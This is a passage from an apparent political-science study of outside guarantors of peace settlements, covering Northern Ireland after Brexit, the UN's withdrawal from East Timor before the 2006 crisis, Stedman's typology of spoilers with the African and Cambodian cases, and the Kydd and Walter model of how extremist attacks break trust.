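In the 1998 treaty, Britain and Ireland describe themselves as "partners in the European Union". Shared membership had removed the need for customs checks at the land border, and it let ministers and officials meet constantly without causing a diplomatic dispute over Northern Ireland. In 2016 the UK voted to leave the EU, although 56 percent of voters in Northern Ireland voted to stay.

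McGuinness resigned in January 2017 over the DUP's handling of a costly green-energy scheme, and his resignation also removed the DUP First Minister from office. That June the British government lost its majority and began to rely on the DUP's ten members of Parliament to stay in power, although the DUP was a party to the dispute and the treaty required the government to be impartial.

Britain passed budgets and let civil servants take some decisions, but it did not formally restore direct rule, which now required a new law. Ireland said it would not accept rule by Britain alone and pressed for a meeting of the Intergovernmental Conference, which met in July 2018 for the first time in more than a decade. For almost three years, none of this brought the parties back into government.

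The DUP and Sinn Féin both lost votes in the British election of December 2019, and the British government no longer needed the DUP's support. Health workers were also on strike. In January 2020 the British and Irish ministers, Julian Smith and Simon Coveney, published a draft deal before the parties had accepted it, and Smith warned that he would call an Assembly election if they refused. Two days later the parties were back in government. The two governments' joint pressure worked quickly, but only after the election had weakened both parties.

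By then Britain and the EU had agreed the Northern Ireland Protocol. It kept Northern Ireland under many EU rules for goods, which avoided a hard border with Ireland but required checks on goods arriving from the rest of the UK. Ireland had negotiated on the EU's side. Unionists thought the checks weakened the Union and that Dublin had helped to bring this about, while nationalists thought Britain was putting Brexit ahead of the Agreement.

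Britain and the European Union also both tested the Protocol's limits. In September 2020 a British minister admitted that a new bill would break international law in a "specific and limited way", and Joe Biden, then a US presidential candidate, warned that a trade deal depended on respect for the Agreement. Britain dropped the offending clauses. In January 2021 the European Commission moved to override part of the Protocol to control vaccine exports, then reversed itself within hours.

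The DUP's First Minister resigned in February 2022 to protest against the Protocol. Sinn Féin won the most seats in that May's election, and the DUP would not serve in a new government. Britain cut Assembly members' pay and repeatedly put off another election. It also introduced a bill to override the Protocol, then abandoned it in February 2023 when it agreed the Windsor Framework with the EU. The Framework reduced checks on goods staying in Northern Ireland and gave Assembly members a limited way to object to new EU rules, but the DUP still refused to return to government.

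The Democratic Unionist Party returned to power-sharing in February 2024, after Britain offered further changes to the checks on goods from Great Britain and £3.3 billion for public services. Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill became the first nationalist First Minister. Ireland had little part in that deal, so the recovery owed more to British money and bargaining than to the joint guarantee. The wider quarrel between Britain and the EU has cooled. In a statement that the Council of the European Union published in November 2026, the two sides promised to protect the Windsor Framework's role in avoiding a hard border.

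### Ireland takes Britain to court

In 2014 the two governments and most of the main parties agreed on ways to deal with killings during the Troubles. Britain later departed from that agreement unilaterally with its Legacy Act of 2023, which offered conditional immunity to people who had committed Troubles-era crimes and replaced inquests and police investigations with inquiries by a new body. All the main parties north and south opposed the Act, according to The Irish Times' *Irish government ‘right’ on concerns over discredited North legacy law* (2026).

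Ireland could not block the Act through the Intergovernmental Conference, so it brought a case at the European Court of Human Rights. This route was useful because the Agreement had required Britain to write the European Convention on Human Rights into Northern Ireland's law. The Convention let Ireland take the dispute to a court outside both countries, which the 1998 treaty did not.

A Belfast court ruled in 2024 that the immunity scheme breached the Convention. Labour, which had pledged to replace the Act, took office that July and agreed a Joint Framework with Ireland in September 2025. The Irish Times reports that in January 2026 the Northern Ireland secretary, Hilary Benn, told the House of Commons that Ireland had been "correct". The Irish case added to the pressure on Britain, but the Belfast ruling and the change of government probably mattered more.

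Ireland has kept its case open. In May the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the British government's appeal against rulings on parts of the Act. The judges found that the victims who brought the challenge had not shown that the new body's inquiries would breach the Convention. Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister), declined to say what would happen to Ireland's case, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach calls for ‘continued progress’ on NI legacy law* (2026). The DUP leader, Gavin Robinson, called Ireland's case a "disgrace" and complained that Ireland had held no parallel inquiry into the 1998 bombing of Omagh.

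In the Joint Framework, each government promised something the other needs. Britain would reform the investigative body, and Ireland would share evidence with it. Ireland's Department of Justice, Home Affairs and Migration says it must wait for Britain's Troubles Bill to become law before presenting its own bill.

Britain has since changed its bill to reassure army veterans. One amendment would require the Attorney General for England and Wales, a political appointee, to approve Troubles-related prosecutions. An Irish parliamentary committee urged its government to oppose the amendment and to maintain the court case until Britain had addressed concerns about inquests (Sherlock, *Irish Government should oppose aspects of UK Troubles Bill, committee says*). The House of Commons had passed the bill by then, and it cleared its second reading in the House of Lords in early December (The Irish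 Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026). According to *Lords accused of risking veterans’ protection as Troubles legislation faces fresh threat* (LondonLovesBusiness), the bill must complete its remaining stages by 29 April 2027.

### A parade and another near-collapse

In autumn 2026 the Parades Commission, a public body that rules on disputed marches, allowed the Protestant Orange Order to march down the mainly nationalist Garvaghy Road in Portadown. It would have been the Order's first march there in almost 30 years. Protesters, O'Neill among them, filled the road on 27 September. After a two-week stand-off, Benn's successor, Chris Bryant, overruled the commission and banned the march.

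The three main unionist parties backed a motion to exclude O'Neill from office for a year, arguing that she had broken her pledge to uphold the law. She replied that "when the law is wrong, I will stand firmly against it". Such a motion needs majorities of both nationalist and unionist members (The Irish Times, *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill*, 2026), so unionists alone could not vote her out.

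The DUP could still have removed O'Neill by withdrawing her deputy, Emma Little-Pengelly. DUP MP Carla Lockhart resigned as a party officer because the leadership would not withdraw Little-Pengelly (*Carla Lockhart resigns from DUP position over Garvaghy Road*, The Irish Times, 2026). Instead, Little-Pengelly stopped attending joint engagements and refused the permission O'Neill needed to attend official events alone, which O'Neill called "undemocratic" (*O'Neill hits out at 'undemocratic' DUP block of engagements*, The Journal). Both parties had stayed in government, though they were barely cooperating.

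### Why has the settlement survived?

Michael Kerr's *Imposing Power-Sharing* (2005), which compares Northern Ireland with Lebanon, credits power-sharing mostly to outside powers. In his account, local leaders would not have built or kept it unaided, and it worked when the states backing them pressed for it together. On this view, the two guarantors helped most by ruling out alternatives that each community might have preferred, since unionists could not persuade London to restore majority rule and nationalists could not persuade Dublin to demand unity without consent.

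Kerr's argument explains the return of shared government better than the continued peace. The St Andrews Agreement is strong evidence for the argument. The failure of power-sharing in 1974 also fits, because Britain would not use its army to break the strike and Ireland's constitution still claimed the territory. But if peace depended on the two governments' joint pressure, their quarrels over Brexit should have been far more dangerous than they were.

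American and European support helped the two governments. George Mitchell, who belonged to neither side, chaired the talks, and EU money paid for cross-community projects. Washington also had influence with Sinn Féin, which raised funds in the United States. But neither Washington nor the EU could make the DUP take office in 2022, so outside support seems to have aided the governments' success more than it caused it.

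Military stalemate explains why the peace began. By about 1990, leaders on both sides had reason to think that the IRA could not drive Britain out and that the British army could not wipe out the IRA. The stalemate ended when the IRA disarmed in 2005. Britain has been much stronger since then, but it has not used its advantage to exclude nationalists from government.

Local consent best explains what happened next. Most people in both communities had voted for the Agreement or come to live with it, and Sinn Féin was gaining more from elections than the IRA had gained from its campaign. Small groups still reject the settlement, but they have not drawn the larger parties back towards violence. The New IRA claimed attacks on two police stations in the spring of 2026, and both governments condemned the attacks in the Northern Ireland Office's *British-Irish Intergovernmental Conference Joint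 Communiqué, 30 April 2026* (2026). Consent to share a government has been much weaker than consent to live in peace, and the guarantors have mostly had to work on getting the parties to share power.

The British and Irish governments have not yet had to keep their hardest promise, which is to carry out a vote for Irish unity. If a majority votes for unity, Britain must give up the territory, and Ireland must govern a large unionist minority with the "rigorous impartiality" that the treaty now requires of Britain. In the 2021 census, people from a Catholic background outnumbered those from a Protestant background for the first time, but many Catholics do not want a united Ireland and many voters identify with neither community.

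## East Timor, 1999–2012: peacekeepers who left too early

East Timor belongs with the other cases because the United Nations guaranteed a new political order there and then withdrew, although the territory never had a formal power-sharing settlement between communities. UN officials governed it from 1999 until May 2002, when it became independent as Timor-Leste, and the UN's peacekeeping force left three years later. Within a year the new country's army and police were fighting each other in Dili, the capital, and foreign troops had to return.

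### From governing the country to advising it

Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, as Portuguese rule was ending. In August 1999 a UN mission organised a ballot in which 78 percent of voters chose to leave Indonesia. The Indonesian security forces then unleashed militias that killed about 1,500 people. An Australian-led force restored order, and UN troops took over from it in February 2000, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Peacekeeping Force*.

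The Security Council gave the UN's transitional administration, UNTAET, all legislative and executive power, including control of the courts (United Nations press release, 1999). Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1410* (2002), its successor, UNMISET, supported the independent government. UNOTIL, which followed under *Resolution 1599* (2005), was a small political mission that trained and advised Timorese officials.

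| Mission | Period | Largest authorised strength |
|---|---|---|
| UNTAET | October 1999 – May 2002 | 8,950 troops, 200 military observers, 1,640 police |
| UNMISET | May 2002 – May 2005 | 5,000 troops (including 120 observers), 1,250 police |
| UNOTIL | May 2005 – August 2006 | 45 civilian, 60 police and 15 military advisers |

The UN Security Council slowed the withdrawal after a deadly riot in Dili in December 2002, attacks by former militiamen, and a report by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, of a "significant deterioration" in security (UN News, *Timor-Leste*). In May 2004 the UN handed control of the police to the Timorese government. By April 2005 only 466 UN troops remained, according to Agence France-Presse's *UN extends East Timor mission* (2005).

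### An army and a police force at odds

The army grew out of FALINTIL, the guerrilla force that had fought Indonesia. In 1987 its commander, Xanana Gusmão, later the country's first president, had cut its ties with FRETILIN, the largest independence party, and much of the party's leadership still resented the break. According to the *Report of the United Nations Independent Special Commission of Inquiry for Timor-Leste* (2006), UNTAET gave in to pressure from Gusmão in late 2000 and let FALINTIL choose the new army's members, which shut out FRETILIN's leaders. UNTAET built the police around Timorese who had served in the Indonesian police.

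FRETILIN won 55 of the 88 seats in the assembly elected in 2001, and after independence it governed alone under Prime Minister Mari Alkatiri. No agreement reserved ministries for its rivals or gave them a say in running the police. Many people came to see the army as loyal to the president and the police as loyal to the prime minister, though the commission found that factions cut across both forces.

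The interior minister, Rogério Lobato, wanted paramilitary police units, which the army resented. The government could not obtain weapons for them while the UN controlled the police. That control ended on 20 May 2004, and the next day the government received 180 assault rifles from Malaysia. The same year, soldiers attacked a police station in the eastern town of Los Palos.

Both forces also suffered from suspicion between easterners and westerners. Easterners made up 56 percent of the first soldiers but only about 35 percent of the population. By 2006 recruitment had corrected the overall imbalance, but easterners still held about half the officers' posts. Lobato had recruited one of his new police units mainly in the west. Witnesses disagreed about whether the regional division was old or new, but most told the commission that groups with political interests exploited it during the crisis.

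### From a petition to a battle

In January 2006, 159 soldiers signed a petition alleging mismanagement and discrimination in the army. The petitioners left their barracks the next month, without their weapons. In March the army's commander, Taur Matan Ruak, announced the dismissal of almost 600 soldiers, about two-fifths of the force. Around 200 of them had long been absent without leave and were not petitioners. The army's rules required it to review each case individually, but it did not. Gusmão then told the nation that the decision was unjust and repeated the petitioners' claim that easterners discriminated against westerners. Youths from the two regions were soon fighting in Dili.

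A demonstration by the dismissed soldiers turned violent on 28 April, and five people died over two days. Alkatiri sent in the army without a written order or Gusmão's agreement. On 3 May Major Alfredo Reinado deserted with a group of military police and their weapons. Five days later Lobato began giving police rifles to civilians, starting with 15 from the Malaysian shipment. After Reinado's group ambushed soldiers and police on 23 May, the army gave weapons to 206 people, including former guerrillas and 64 police officers.

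On 25 May a warning shot by a police officer set off a battle between soldiers and police at the national police headquarters. UN advisers arranged a ceasefire, collected the officers' weapons and led them away on foot behind a UN flag. Soldiers opened fire on the column, killing eight police officers and wounding 27. The commission did not hold UNOTIL responsible for the shooting, since the army's commander had also expected the ceasefire to hold. But it found that UNOTIL had not assembled a crisis team, made a collective plan or given the advisers specific instructions.

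The commission reported up to 38 deaths and 69 injuries in April and May, but cautioned that the figures were hard to confirm. About 150,000 people fled their homes, in a country of roughly a million. Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand and Portugal sent troops. Lobato and Alkatiri both resigned in June.

UN News' *UN's Timor-Leste mission extended briefly while Council mulls future options* (2006) reported that Annan proposed a new mission with more than 1,600 police. The Council created it in August as UNMIT, which stayed until 31 December 2012. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 2* reports that Council members were inclined to leave the Australian-led troops outside the UN mission, partly because the Timorese government did not want them to become a UN force.

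### Who wanted the UN to stay?

Before the peacekeepers left, Timor-Leste's government asked for another year of help. Alkatiri made the request in a January 2005 letter to Annan, which Guterres (2005) circulated in *Letter dated 23 February 2005 from the Permanent Representative of Timor-Leste*. Alkatiri wanted about 41 military liaison officers for the Indonesian border, 58 civilian trainers and 62 police trainers, and suggested a small detachment to protect the liaison officers. But he also described the country as "securely anchored on the path towards democracy, peace and development", which made the request sound less urgent.

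Annan recommended a smaller mission than Alkatiri had requested, but still included a back-up force of 144 soldiers. He warned that withdrawing UNMISET could harm stability, and noted clashes between the army and the police. *Tangible Progress Made Building Timor-Leste's Democratic Institutions, but Major Challenges Remain* (United Nations, 2005) records the Council's debate that February. Argentina warned that a hasty withdrawal could undo what the UN had achieved, and hoped Timor-Leste would not repeat Haiti's experience. The United States said the country no longer needed peacekeepers and UNMISET should end in May. Britain wanted a small political mission with a clear exit strategy. Australia favoured a continued UN presence, but thought the external threat no longer justified peacekeepers on the border.

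The Council created UNOTIL but did not approve the 144 soldiers. In May a senior UN peacekeeping official, Hédi Annabi, told members that the soldiers' departure would leave gaps at the border, according to a UN record of the meeting. He also said that some people called the UN's work in the country a "remarkable success story".

The disagreement was narrow, since even supporters of a longer stay were thinking mainly about the Indonesian border and the training of officials. Nobody in these exchanges proposed keeping a force in Dili that could separate the Timorese army from the police. The foreign minister, José Ramos-Horta, told the Council that his government had not asked to keep a 125-strong international response unit, because it had never needed one. He praised the "remarkable discipline" of the Police Reserve Unit, one of the new paramilitary units. Fifteen months later, ten of its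 officers were with Reinado at the ambush.

### Did the early departure cause the relapse?

The timing makes the claim plausible. The army and police had quarrelled for years, but they fought a battle in the capital only after the peacekeepers had gone. The UN's control of the police had also delayed the arrival of heavier weapons, some of which later reached civilians.

The events of late May are better evidence that the peacekeepers left too early. By the evening of 24 May, several people had warned the police of an attack on their headquarters, and a UN police officer had reported machine guns on the roof of a building the army was using. UNOTIL had a day's warning but no troops to send. The army had lost many of its 1,435 soldiers by then, so a few hundred well-armed peacekeepers in Dili might have kept the two sides apart.

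But the quarrel began while the UN was still there. UNTAET had set up both forces and let one political camp control the army's recruitment. When the riot of December 2002 broke out, the UN had thousands of troops in the country and commanded its police. UN troops were still there in 2004, when soldiers attacked the Los Palos police station. The commission blamed the crisis largely on weak institutions and weak rule of law. The army had no established procedure for handling a complaint like the petitioners', and the defence ministry had filled only four of its 18 civil service posts.

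A longer stay would therefore have helped only if the UN had used it differently. Another year of border patrols and computer training would not have settled who controlled the police. A peacekeeping force in Dili with orders to intervene could have made an attack much riskier, while UN officials pressed the government to audit its weapons and give dismissed soldiers a fair hearing. Ministers might still have refused, since Timor-Leste was by then a sovereign state.

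The peacekeepers' early departure removed the best means of keeping the dispute from becoming a battle, though it probably did not cause the dispute. Walter would have a guarantor wait for a new government and army before leaving. Timor-Leste had both by 2002, but the army later became one of the parties to the fighting.

UNMIT's record supports this limited conclusion. In February 2008 Reinado's men shot and badly wounded President Ramos-Horta, even though UN police and Australian-led troops were in the country. Reinado died in the attack. This time the army and police did not fight each other. The foreign presence may have helped, but so may the shock of 2006 and the two forces' decision to hunt the rebels together.

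### Deciding when to leave

The UN's mandates in Timor-Leste kept expiring on 20 May, the anniversary of independence. In 2004 the Security Council extended UNMISET for a further "consolidation" phase. That November its members backed a final extension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Speakers Support Extension of Timor-Leste Mission for Final Six Months* (2004). Three months later Ramos-Horta asked for another six months or a year. He admitted that he had made the same request the year before and had been too optimistic.

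A fixed withdrawal date gives local officials a reason to prepare and stops a mission from always finding one more task to finish. But anyone planning violence also knows how long to wait. Leaving only when the country meets certain conditions avoids that problem, provided the UN chooses the right ones. In 2005 diplomats could point to peaceful local elections, a provisional border agreement with Indonesia and a large church-led protest that the police had handled without violence. These were good signs, but none showed whether the army and police would obey the law in a dispute with each other.

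UNMIT later tied part of its exit to conditions. Between 2009 and 2011 it returned control of policing district by district, after joint assessments of whether the Timorese police were ready. There was no breakdown on the scale of 2006 in the years after it left, but the country also had much more oil revenue to spend by then, so the assessments may not explain the difference.

The governments that pay for a mission have their own reasons to end it. The United States, which paid roughly a quarter of the UN's peacekeeping budget, argued in 2005 that Timor-Leste should become self-reliant. It did not cite the cost, but a political mission was much cheaper than a peacekeeping one. Ramos-Horta said his government needed 68 civilian advisers but had been advised not to ask for more than 58, and the Council approved 45. In May 2006, after the first deaths, the United States still thought it was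 the wrong time to set up a new UN office and preferred to extend UNOTIL for a month, according to a UN summary.

Suppose another year of peacekeeping costs $50 million, and a relapse would cost the same governments $500 million in new missions. The extra year pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a relapse by more than 10 percentage points. But nobody can measure that reduction in advance. Leaving also saves money in this year's budget, while a later government may have to pay for a relapse.

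The same calculation could justify extending the mission every year, especially if its presence lets local leaders put off difficult decisions. After more than six years of UN help, foreign judges still heard most of Timor-Leste's important cases. Denmark argued in 2005 that the UN should reduce its advisers so that Timorese officials could take charge. This was reasonable for judges and accountants, since local staff may never learn jobs that foreigners do well for them. The argument was weaker for soldiers, because a small reserve force need not run any part of the government.

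Lack of money has since become a more direct reason for withdrawal. In October 2025 UN officials said they would cut about a quarter of the soldiers and police in nine peacekeeping missions, or some 13,000 to 14,000 people, mainly because of a shortfall in American funding. The Security Council had voted that August to end the UN force in southern Lebanon on 31 December 2026, whether or not the Lebanese army was ready to replace it. Peacekeepers lower the risk of renewed war on average, but the effects of removing them may not appear at once. The first deaths of Timor-Leste's 2006 crisis came eleven months after UNMISET ended, so a few quiet months after a withdrawal are weak evidence that it was safe.

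## How guarantors deal with those who wreck settlements

A guarantor that stays in a country must decide what to do when someone attacks the settlement. It can offer the attackers more, fight them or carry on without them, and the wrong choice can make war more likely. The political scientist Stephen Stedman wrote the best-known guide to this choice in 1997. A slightly revised version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests and who use violence to undermine it. Stedman calls the outsiders who oversee a settlement "custodians of peace", whether or not they have promised to enforce it. In the 1990s the main custodian was usually the United Nations.

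Stedman argues partly against Walter. If parties break settlements only because they are afraid to disarm, a credible guarantee should reassure them. Stedman agrees that some parties are afraid, but argues that others want more than the settlement gives them, and that some, perhaps including the Tamil Tigers, do not want to share power on any terms.

### Three types of spoiler

A limited spoiler has a few fixed demands, such as recognition, a share of power or safety for its followers, and may fight hard for them. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the costs and risks are low and settles for less when they rise. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its aims. Red, in the earlier example, behaves like a greedy spoiler because it seizes power only when the odds are good, whereas a total spoiler would rather seize power and be punished than share it.

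Spoilers who have signed an agreement tend to cheat quietly, because they want the process to continue for as long as it helps them. Those outside it usually attack openly, for example by killing moderates. A new leader may make a party easier to deal with if the old one was causing the trouble, but sometimes the trouble comes from the followers, and a leader who wants to compromise may be afraid of them.

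Stedman describes three strategies custodians can use to deal with spoilers. Inducement means giving the spoiler some of what it asks for. Socialisation means setting rules of acceptable conduct, rewarding or punishing the spoiler according to them, and trying to persuade it of their value. Coercion includes threats and force, but custodians have more often used two milder forms. The first is the "departing train" strategy, in which the custodian declares that the peace process will go ahead whether or not the spoiler joins. The second is a threat to withdraw, which puts pressure only on a spoiler that wants the custodian to stay.

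| Type of spoiler | Strategy Stedman recommends | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Inducement, if the other parties can accept its demands | Force may provoke it to escalate |
| Greedy | Long-term socialisation, with some coercion | Concessions alone encourage new demands |
| Total | Force or a departing train | Concessions strengthen it, and withdrawal gives it what it wants |

Guarantors often struggle to tell why a party is violating a settlement. A party that hides its rifles may be frightened, hoping for a better deal or preparing for war. Stedman found that guarantors often offered inducements without asking whether these suited the spoiler. Mediators who had worked for years on an agreement were slow to believe that a signatory had rejected it, and patrons were slow to condemn their clients.

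### Mozambique and Angola

RENAMO, a rebel movement that South Africa had trained, had killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight. It signed a peace agreement with Mozambique's government in October 1992 but soon boycotted the peace process for three months. Mediators told the UN envoy, Aldo Ajello, that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. Ajello used a $15 million Italian fund to help turn RENAMO into a political party, and made the money conditional on RENAMO's compliance. Leaders of neighbouring countries began to treat Dhlakama as a legitimate politician.

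The concessions also encouraged Dhlakama to ask for more. In October 1993 Ajello threatened that the UN would leave, and RENAMO renewed its promises. The threat became less believable as the 1994 election approached, because the UN had spent $800 million and was unlikely to leave before the vote. When Dhlakama tried to boycott the election, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned him that they would not accept any obstruction, while the UN and the United States promised to investigate allegations of fraud. RENAMO took part, lost and entered parliament. Stedman classes RENAMO as a limited spoiler and the case as a success for inducement, though inducement also needed a firm limit. RENAMO took up arms again in 2013, on a much smaller scale.

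Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in May 1991. Both rejected power-sharing because each expected to win the election. A small UN mission watched while the parties tried to demobilise their own armies. By May 1992 about 70 percent of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had reported to assembly points, but only 6,000 had left the ranks. UNITA's army stayed disciplined while many government soldiers deserted. UNITA's generals told their leader, Jonas Savimbi, that a surprise attack could take the country.

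In September 1992 Savimbi won about 40 percent of the presidential vote, against 49.5 percent for President José Eduardo dos Santos. A run-off was due, but Savimbi went back to war, claiming fraud that international observers had not found. American diplomats in the country wanted to give him an ultimatum backed by a threat of force. Officials in Washington, which had long armed UNITA, thought he only wanted a better deal and pressed the Angolan government to share power with him.

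Savimbi kept fighting. He returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government had retaken territory and gained US recognition, and the UN had imposed sanctions on UNITA. By then 300,000 Angolans had died. Stedman classes UNITA as a greedy spoiler and thinks the early concessions convinced Savimbi that outsiders would accept his return to war.

### Two spoilers in Cambodia

Under the 1991 Paris Peace Accords, the UN was to disarm Cambodia's four warring parties and hold an election. One party was the Khmer Rouge, which was responsible for nearly 2 million deaths while in power in the 1970s. Another was the State of Cambodia, the existing government under Hun Sen. In June 1992 the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm. It wanted the UN to dismantle Hun Sen's administration and treated ethnic Vietnamese residents as foreign forces who had to leave.

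The deputy commander of the UN troops in Cambodia favoured a show of strength against the Khmer Rouge. Yasushi Akashi, the head of the mission, thought the countries that had supplied troops would oppose a war. He also feared that weakening the Khmer Rouge would tempt Hun Sen's side to try for outright victory. So he went ahead with the election and left the Khmer Rouge free to join. China and Thailand, its former backers, came to support the vote, and UN troops moved to protect it. The Khmer Rouge increased its attacks on the UN but did not launch an offensive against the election, which took place in May 1993. The group split in 1996 and soon collapsed.

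This success made the UN dependent on the parties that had stayed in the process. Akashi did little to stop Hun Sen's police from assaulting and killing opposition members during the campaign. The royalist party FUNCINPEC won anyway. Hun Sen's party then organised riots, and some of its officials declared the secession of one region. The UN accepted a coalition that gave the party more power than its votes had earned, which rewarded it for spoiling. In July 1997 Hun Sen attacked FUNCINPEC and drove its leader into exile. He remained prime minister until 2023.

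### Rwanda and the threat to leave

In August 1993 Rwanda's government and a mostly Tutsi rebel force, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, agreed to share power and merge their armies. The agreement excluded a party of Hutu extremists, and both sides hoped a strong UN force would contain them. The UN, which had just had a bad experience in Somalia, sent fewer troops than the parties had agreed on, and fewer than the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, thought necessary.

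On 11 January 1994 Dallaire told UN headquarters that a government defector had warned of militias training for genocide and of an extremist plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the UN out. The Beirut bombings had seemed to show that this tactic worked. Dallaire asked to search for weapons independently. Headquarters told him to do so only with local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

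In early 1994, President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda was delaying the new power-sharing government. On 5 April the Security Council extended the UN mission but warned that it would leave if the parties did not comply with the settlement. Habyarimana agreed the next day to install the government, and assassins killed him that night. Extremists then began a genocide in which more than 800,000 people died. The Presidential Guard killed ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been trying to protect the prime minister. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270.

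Stedman argues that the UN treated two spoilers as one. Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who feared his own followers, and the threat of withdrawal influenced him. The extremists were total spoilers who wanted the UN gone, so the same threat encouraged them. The wrong diagnosis was only part of the failure, because the UN also did not act on a largely accurate warning that Dallaire had passed on in January. Acting on it would have required a stronger force and a willingness to take casualties. Stedman himself finds that UN members were only minimally committed to the peace process and ignored information that called for sacrifices.

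### Does type matter more than opportunity?

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006), argue that whether a party wrecks a settlement depends much more on its opportunities and relative power than on which fixed type of spoiler it is. A party that can gain a lot by breaking a settlement is likely to try, while even a ruthless party may settle if it cannot win.

Stedman's own cases support much of this criticism. UNITA had diamond mines and a large army ready to fight, whereas RENAMO had no comparable income and only a few thousand soldiers in reserve. Savimbi negotiated after he had lost ground. Perhaps he and Dhlakama wanted much the same thing and only Savimbi had a realistic chance of taking it. Stedman may also have worked backwards from the outcome, calling Dhlakama's aims limited because he later accepted defeat. Stedman says he relied on evidence of each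 party's intentions at the time, but most experts on the region then doubted that RENAMO could change.

A defender of Stedman can reply that his theory already includes opportunity, since a greedy spoiler's demands depend on what it would have to sacrifice and risk. Stedman also says that inducement worked in Mozambique partly because RENAMO had no other source of money. Power alone does not explain what a party will do with it, since, as Stedman points out, some winners of civil wars have slaughtered their opponents and others have not.

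Angola's war ended within weeks of government soldiers killing UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002. This is what one would expect if he had been the main obstacle to peace, but UNITA was also close to military defeat by then, which could also explain why the war ended.

A guarantor is probably safer starting with what a party can do than with what it wants, because soldiers and diamond sales are easier to observe than intentions. Demobilising UNITA before the election and cutting off its income would have made sense whether Savimbi was a "greedy" spoiler, who would adjust his aims to the risks, or a "total" one, who would accept only complete power. His aims mattered more once the United States had to decide whether to offer him a share of power.

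### Who gets the label?

Guarantors decide whom to call a spoiler, and they often helped write the agreement. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, critics find Stedman's definition of a spoiler narrow and pejorative. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises an article arguing that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling. Stedman concedes that the Khmer Rouge had some grounds for complaining that the UN did not control Hun Sen's administration. In Lebanon, Syria could treat General Aoun as a spoiler for rejecting a settlement that let Syrian troops stay.

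Stedman answers that custodians cannot avoid such judgments, because doing nothing about an attack amounts to deciding to tolerate it. He wants them to agree on which demands are legitimate, as they did over the Khmer Rouge but not over Rwanda's extremists. Agreement makes it harder for one patron to protect its client, but it does not guarantee a fair settlement, since governments can agree on bad terms.

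### How an attack breaks trust

Extremists can wreck a settlement without defeating anyone if they make moderates on the two sides distrust each other. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter modelled this in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002). After an attack, the targeted side has to guess whether the other side's moderate leaders could not stop it or chose not to. In their model, extremists are more likely to succeed when those leaders look strong, because the targeted side then has more reason to think they let the attack happen.

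Suppose Blue is 60 percent sure that Red's leaders are sincere and will abandon the settlement if that confidence drops below 50 percent. If Red's leaders are strong, extremists manage an attack 10 percent of the time when the leaders are sincere and 60 percent of the time when they are not. The chance that the leaders are sincere and an attack occurs is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent, and the chance that they are insincere and an attack occurs is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. After an attack, Blue's confidence is 6 out of 30, or 20 percent, and it abandons the settlement. If Red's leaders are weak, extremists might succeed half the time even when the leaders are sincere, and still 60 percent of the time when they are not. An attack then lowers Blue's confidence only to about 56 percent, so the settlement survives.

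The Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s roughly follow this pattern. The talks survived attacks by the militant group Hamas in 1993 and 1994, when few Israelis expected the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to control every militant. In January 1996 Arafat won a landslide election. When Hamas bombers struck again within weeks, many Israelis concluded that he was unwilling to stop them, and in May Israel's voters replaced the Labour government with a more hard-line one. But the 1996 bombings also killed more people in a shorter time, so Arafat's apparent strength may not have been the only difference.

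Outsiders can help by monitoring what each side does, as Kydd and Walter's *The Strategies of Terrorism* recommends. Suppose a trusted monitor reports that Red's leaders are cracking down on the extremists. If such a report is 90 percent likely when the leaders are sincere and 20 percent likely when they are not, Blue's confidence in their sincerity recovers from 20 to about 53 percent, just enough to save the settlement. Northern Ireland's disarmament commissions gave unionists this kind of evidence. But if Red's leaders are protecting the extremists, an honest monitor's reports will hasten the settlement's collapse.

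Kydd and Walter think enforcement is even better than monitoring, because a side that betrays the other loses more, so the other can continue with less trust in it. If the settlement will make one side much stronger, they suggest terms that limit the shift in power. The stronger side can also join a body such as the European Union, where it would lose a great deal by mistreating a minority.

### When the guarantor is the spoiler

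Stedman's strategies assume that the custodian wants the settlement to work, though he warns that a spoiler's patron is the biggest potential liability among the outside states and could also influence its client. France had helped mediate Rwanda's agreement, but French arms arrived there in January 1994 in violation of it. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (Ogutcu Fu, 2020) argues that states that intervene in a civil war keep influencing their wartime ally after the parties make peace.

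A guarantor can also be the one that breaks the settlement, as Greece did in Cyprus and Syria did in Lebanon. Local parties can rarely coerce a guarantor stronger than they are, so they need another outsider to do it. In Lebanon, no outsider did so until 2004.

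## Whether a guarantor must be neutral

A guarantor that favours one party may wreck the settlement it promised to protect. Many diplomats and scholars hold that anyone who helps to end a war should have no stake in who wins. The political scientist Saadia Touval disputed this in 1975, arguing that rivals often accept biased intermediaries and that such intermediaries often succeed. He later wrote with William Zartman that "leverage is the ticket to mediation".

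Most of the debate since then has been about mediators, and its conclusions do not necessarily apply to guarantors, because the bias that can make a mediator's warning more convincing can also make a guarantor's punishments one-sided.

### Why Red may ignore a neutral mediator

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, studied a common tactic in which a mediator warns one side that the other will fight unless given a concession. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, and Argentina lost the war. But Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if he had thought the British were bluffing.

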